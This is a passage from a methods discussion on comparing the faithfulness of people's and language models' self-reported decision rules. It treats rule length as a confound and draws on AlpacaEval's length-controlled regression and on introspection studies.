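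Whether to control for length depends on the question. Someone deciding how far to rely on a stated rule needs to know how often decisions break the rules that people and models normally give, whatever their length. Controlling for length is useful for comparing self-knowledge, because it helps show whether the groups would differ if their rules were equally long.

Both answers can be true. If people sorted by "red" and models by the long "and" rule from the card example, and everyone reported truthfully, the models would break their rule on 18.5% of members, compared with 5% for people. The models' rules would be a worse guide to their decisions on these cards, even though the models knew their rules as well as people knew theirs.

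### Asking for reports of equal length

A word limit is easy to set and check, but rules of the same length can differ in content. One five-word Zendo rule contained one condition, while another contained three. The limit also has to suit the material. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five ranges, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each test answer with a reference in the same range. This worked well for chat answers, where the judge's preferences came within about 1 percentage point of people's. But a three-word rule and a hundred-word rule would both fall in the lowest range. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that cutting or expanding an answer to fit a range can change its meaning.

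Asking for the same number of clauses causes a different problem. In the earlier example, two reporters sort the 16 cards without mistakes, one by colour alone and one by all four conditions. Each must now state an exact number of clauses, in the order "red", "round", "large", "plain-bordered".

| Clauses required | Violations, sorts by colour | Violations, sorts by all four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 |
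| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 |

The number of clauses the researcher chooses determines which reporter looks more faithful. An upper limit of four clauses would let both report accurately, but their reports would then differ in length again.

Researchers can avoid choosing a single length by asking every reporter for a short rule and a long one, as with the length settings that Siegel and colleagues used for F-AUROC. Comparing the two rules also shows whether the extra clauses add violations because the reporter invented them, or remove violations because they describe conditions the reporter uses.

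People pressed for detail may invent it. None of the studies discussed here varied how much detail people had to give and then checked the reports against their decisions. The closest evidence comes from Morris and colleagues, whose participants had to rate all nine attributes of the homes or films. If this requirement had led people to make up reasons, their ratings of the attributes they claimed to use should have been only weakly related to their choices. But when the researchers dropped attributes that participants rated at or near zero, the average correlation between the reported weights and those fitted to participants' choices was still 0.75 and 0.80 in the two studies of homes, and 0.51 in the study of films.

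Some of the ratings behind those averages could be invented. The same participants first described their choices in their own words, but Morris and colleagues did not analyse these descriptions. Someone could use them to check whether attributes a person rated but had not mentioned affected that person's choices.

Models told to be brief may leave out exceptions they use. In the study by Siegel and colleagues, shorter explanations named fewer of the words that had changed the models' answers. Concise chat answers also seem to lose content. In the study by Hu and colleagues, people preferred GPT-4's concise answers to its ordinary ones only 10.8% of the time, and preferred them to reference answers in the same length range only 29.6% of the time.

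Neither result is about exceptions in rules. To test those, a researcher could ask a model for a short and a long version of its rule and have it judge items that meet the exception. If the model's decisions follow an exception that appears only in the long version, the short version has left out a condition the model uses.

### Supplying the form of the report

Giving reports a fixed form removes most differences in length, as in *Worth the Weight*. The simplest form is a choice between listed rules. In ArticulateRules, a dataset built by Sherburn and colleagues in 2024, a model is given labelled strings of words and either writes the rule or chooses between two, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" and "starts with the word 'lizard'". On the three kinds of rule it had classified best, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time but wrote an acceptable rule only 71.88% of the time. The fine-tuned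 GPT-3 that never stated its rule correctly still chose the right one more than half the time for six of ten kinds of rule.

With two options, scoring above half only requires doing better than chance. The labelled strings were also in the prompt, so a model could test each option against them without using any information about its own decisions. In a comparison of people and models, the list of options would have to include the rules that reporters actually used, and the right answer should not be noticeably longer or shorter than the others.

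Numerical weights are a more flexible form of report. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which reported a number from −100 to 100 for each of five attributes. Partway through training, the weights behind the model's choices already correlated 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Every scored report contained the same five names and five numbers, so length can't explain why the reports became more accurate.

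The form also works for preferences that nobody trained into the model. Plunkett and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make choices on behalf of 100 new characters, based on what it assumed they would like. Its reports correlated at 0.46 with the weights behind its choices, and at 0.71 after training on examples of accurate reports about other characters.

Both studies discarded reports that left out an attribute or invented one. Atkinson and colleagues required the five names to match exactly. Discarding such reports is reasonable when the aim is to compare numbers, but one would expect terse people to leave attributes out and wordy models to invent them. A study of both groups should therefore state how many reports it discarded from each.

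People have used similar forms for decades. Besides the correlation of about 0.80 mentioned above, Morris and colleagues found average correlations of 0.86 in a second study of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. They also asked participants to tick the attributes they had cared about and pick the one they had used most, so that not everyone had to give graded weights.

This precaution matters because studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes. Morris and colleagues found that only 40% of their participants chose that way. Older studies may therefore have marked down people who truthfully said they used only one attribute.

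People also do worse in some settings. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* compared the weights behind parents' choices of school with the importance they gave to seven attributes, and the average correlation was 0.39. The study estimated that following their own stated weights would have changed 16.41% of the parents' choices. That percentage is easier to compare with a violation rate than a correlation is, but it compares two sets of predicted choices rather than the stated weights with the actual choices.

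The correlations in these studies don't all measure the same thing, so ranking people and models by them would be a mistake. Plunkett and colleagues pooled the attributes of all their characters. Atkinson and colleagues calculated a correlation for each character and averaged them, and Morris and colleagues did the same for each person. The study of parents calculated one correlation per attribute, across parents.

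Supplying the vocabulary also excludes reasons the researcher didn't think of, like o3's rule about the colour with the largest number. Weights also don't show how the conditions combine. Someone who sorts cards by "red or round, but not both" uses colour and shape on every card. But half of the red cards and half of the blue cards fit the rule, as do half of the round cards and half of the square ones. A model that adds up separate weights will therefore give colour and shape a weight of zero, and an honest report that both mattered will look wrong.

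People's reports of how they combined attributes seem less accurate than their reports of which attributes mattered. Morris and colleagues described three common shortcuts, such as choosing by a single attribute, and asked participants whether they had used each one. Between 35% and 47% identified the method that best fitted their choices, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

### How AlpacaEval adjusts for length

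When reports already differ in length, researchers can try to correct for the difference statistically. The best-known precedent is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). AlpacaEval uses a language model as a judge to compare a tested model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer. When the baseline model was compared with its own ordinary answers, its win rate was 22.9% if it was told to be concise and 64.3% if it was told to be verbose.

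The correction has three steps.

1. Use the results of all the models on the leaderboard to estimate how difficult each instruction is.
2. For each tested model, fit a regression in which the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) is the sum of a term for the model, a term for length and a term for the instruction.
3. Set the length term to zero, as if both answers were equally long, and average the predicted chance of winning over all the instructions.

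The length term is

φ · tanh(Δ / *s*),

where Δ is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, *s* is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word counts for less as the difference grows. Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 1, the instruction term is zero, and the tested answer is longer by one standard deviation. The length term is then 0.76, the log-odds are 0.36, and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. Without the length term, it is 40%.

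After the correction, the baseline's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and verbose prompts. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase might be due to chance (p = 0.07). *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a correction of this kind that is built into a similar test, Arena-Hard-v2.

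Hu and colleagues object that the corrected win rate can be far from what people prefer. They compared three sets of GPT-4 answers with GPT-4's ordinary answers.

| Prompt asked for | Win rate, people | Win rate, judge | Win rate, judge with length correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical answers | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

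The correction makes the judge agree less with people in all three cases, partly because people judged the answers as they were, while the corrected figure estimates what the judge would prefer if the answers were equally long. But Dubois and colleagues also used people's votes on actual answers to show that their correction worked, so they can't entirely dismiss the lower agreement. If the concise answers lost because they said less, the correction gives them credit for content they didn't include.

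### A regression for violations

The same approach can be adapted to rule reports. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) uses a simple version for judges' scores, with terms for the method, the model and the length of the text. For violations, the equation could be

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α + β*M* + γ*C* + δᵢ.

Here *p* is the probability that a reporter's decision on item *i* violates the stated rule. *M* is 1 for a model and 0 for a person, *C* is the number of clauses left after removing inert ones, and δᵢ allows some items to be harder than others. α is the starting level, and γ is the effect of one more clause. The researcher wants to know β, the difference between models and people whose rules have the same number of clauses. If β is 0.7, for example, a model's odds of a violation are about twice a person's. The analysis should also include a term for the individual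 reporter, because otherwise it would treat 16 decisions by one person as if they came from 16 people.

A single value of γ is too simple because it would mix opposite effects on members and non-members. In the card example, going from "red" to the long "and" rule raises the violation rate on members from 5% to 18.5% but lowers it on non-members from 5% to 1.2% on average. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar problem with programs that score chat answers. A length correction fitted to all prompts together can remove the overall link between length and score but still miss, or overcorrect, the link among answers to the same prompt. For rules, γ should at least be allowed to vary with whether the stated rule includes the item and whether its clauses are joined by "and" or "or".

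### When human and model rules barely overlap in length

Changing the regression's terms won't help if all the people give short rules and all the models give long ones. Suppose every person states one clause, every model states four, and all the test cards are members. The violation rates are 5% and 18.5%, which differ by 1.46 in log-odds. The regression fits these rates whenever β + 3γ = 1.46, and infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this equation, including the three below.

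| Explanation | β | γ | Predicted violation rate for a model with one clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length accounts for the whole difference | 0 | 0.49 | 5% |
| Reporter type accounts for the whole difference | 1.46 | 0 | 18.5% |
| Models are more faithful, but length hides it | −1.46 | 0.98 | 1.2% |

All three fit the data perfectly. More people and models of the same kind would not help distinguish them, because no model in the study gave a one-clause report and no person gave a four-clause report.

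With a little variation in length within each group, the regression can be solved, but its estimate may still be unreliable. Suppose people state one or two clauses and models four or eight, all with the same 5% slip rate per clause. On members, the violation rates are then 5%, 9.8%, 18.5% and 33.7%. A regression that uses the plain number of clauses estimates the models' odds of a violation at about 1.6 times people's at equal length, even though both groups apply each clause equally well. Using the logarithm of the number of clauses removes almost all of this false difference. With real data, the researcher would not know in advance which version to use, and could not check by comparing rules of equal length because the two groups would have none.

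Poor overlap also makes the estimate less precise. Suppose a study has equal numbers of people and models, people average 1.5 clauses and models 4.5, and the standard deviation within each group is 0.5. Reporter type then accounts for 90% of the variation in clause count. In an ordinary linear regression, adjusting for clause count would make the standard error of β about three times as large, and the study would need roughly ten times as many reporters to make up for that.

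The few reporters whose reports overlap in length may be unusual, and this can distort a length correction. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were about as long as the baseline's and much better. The win rate was only 3.7%, but the length correction raised it to 25.9% because the only answers of normal length were the good ones. Similarly, if only very careful people write four clauses, the regression will use their results to predict how everyone else would do with four.

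Dubois and colleagues reduced the manipulated score to 12.2% by adding a penalty that keeps the length effect small unless the data clearly support a larger one. This makes sense for a leaderboard that has to resist cheating, but it would not be neutral here. In the card example, penalizing only γ would give the second row of the table, which attributes the whole difference to the models.

Comparing only rules of the same length avoids assumptions about the shape of the length effect, but it needs enough people and models at each length. Dubois and colleagues tried a similar method, averaging the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, and the truncated answers gained 40.8 percentage points.

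Researchers should plot the clause counts for people and models before fitting anything. If the counts barely overlap, asking each person and model for both a short and a long rule can create the missing cases and show how the violation rate changes with length for the same reporter. The quality of those cases depends on the clauses people add to their long rules and the exceptions models keep in their short ones. If the counts still don't overlap, researchers should report the unadjusted violation rates and clause counts and give no estimate of β.
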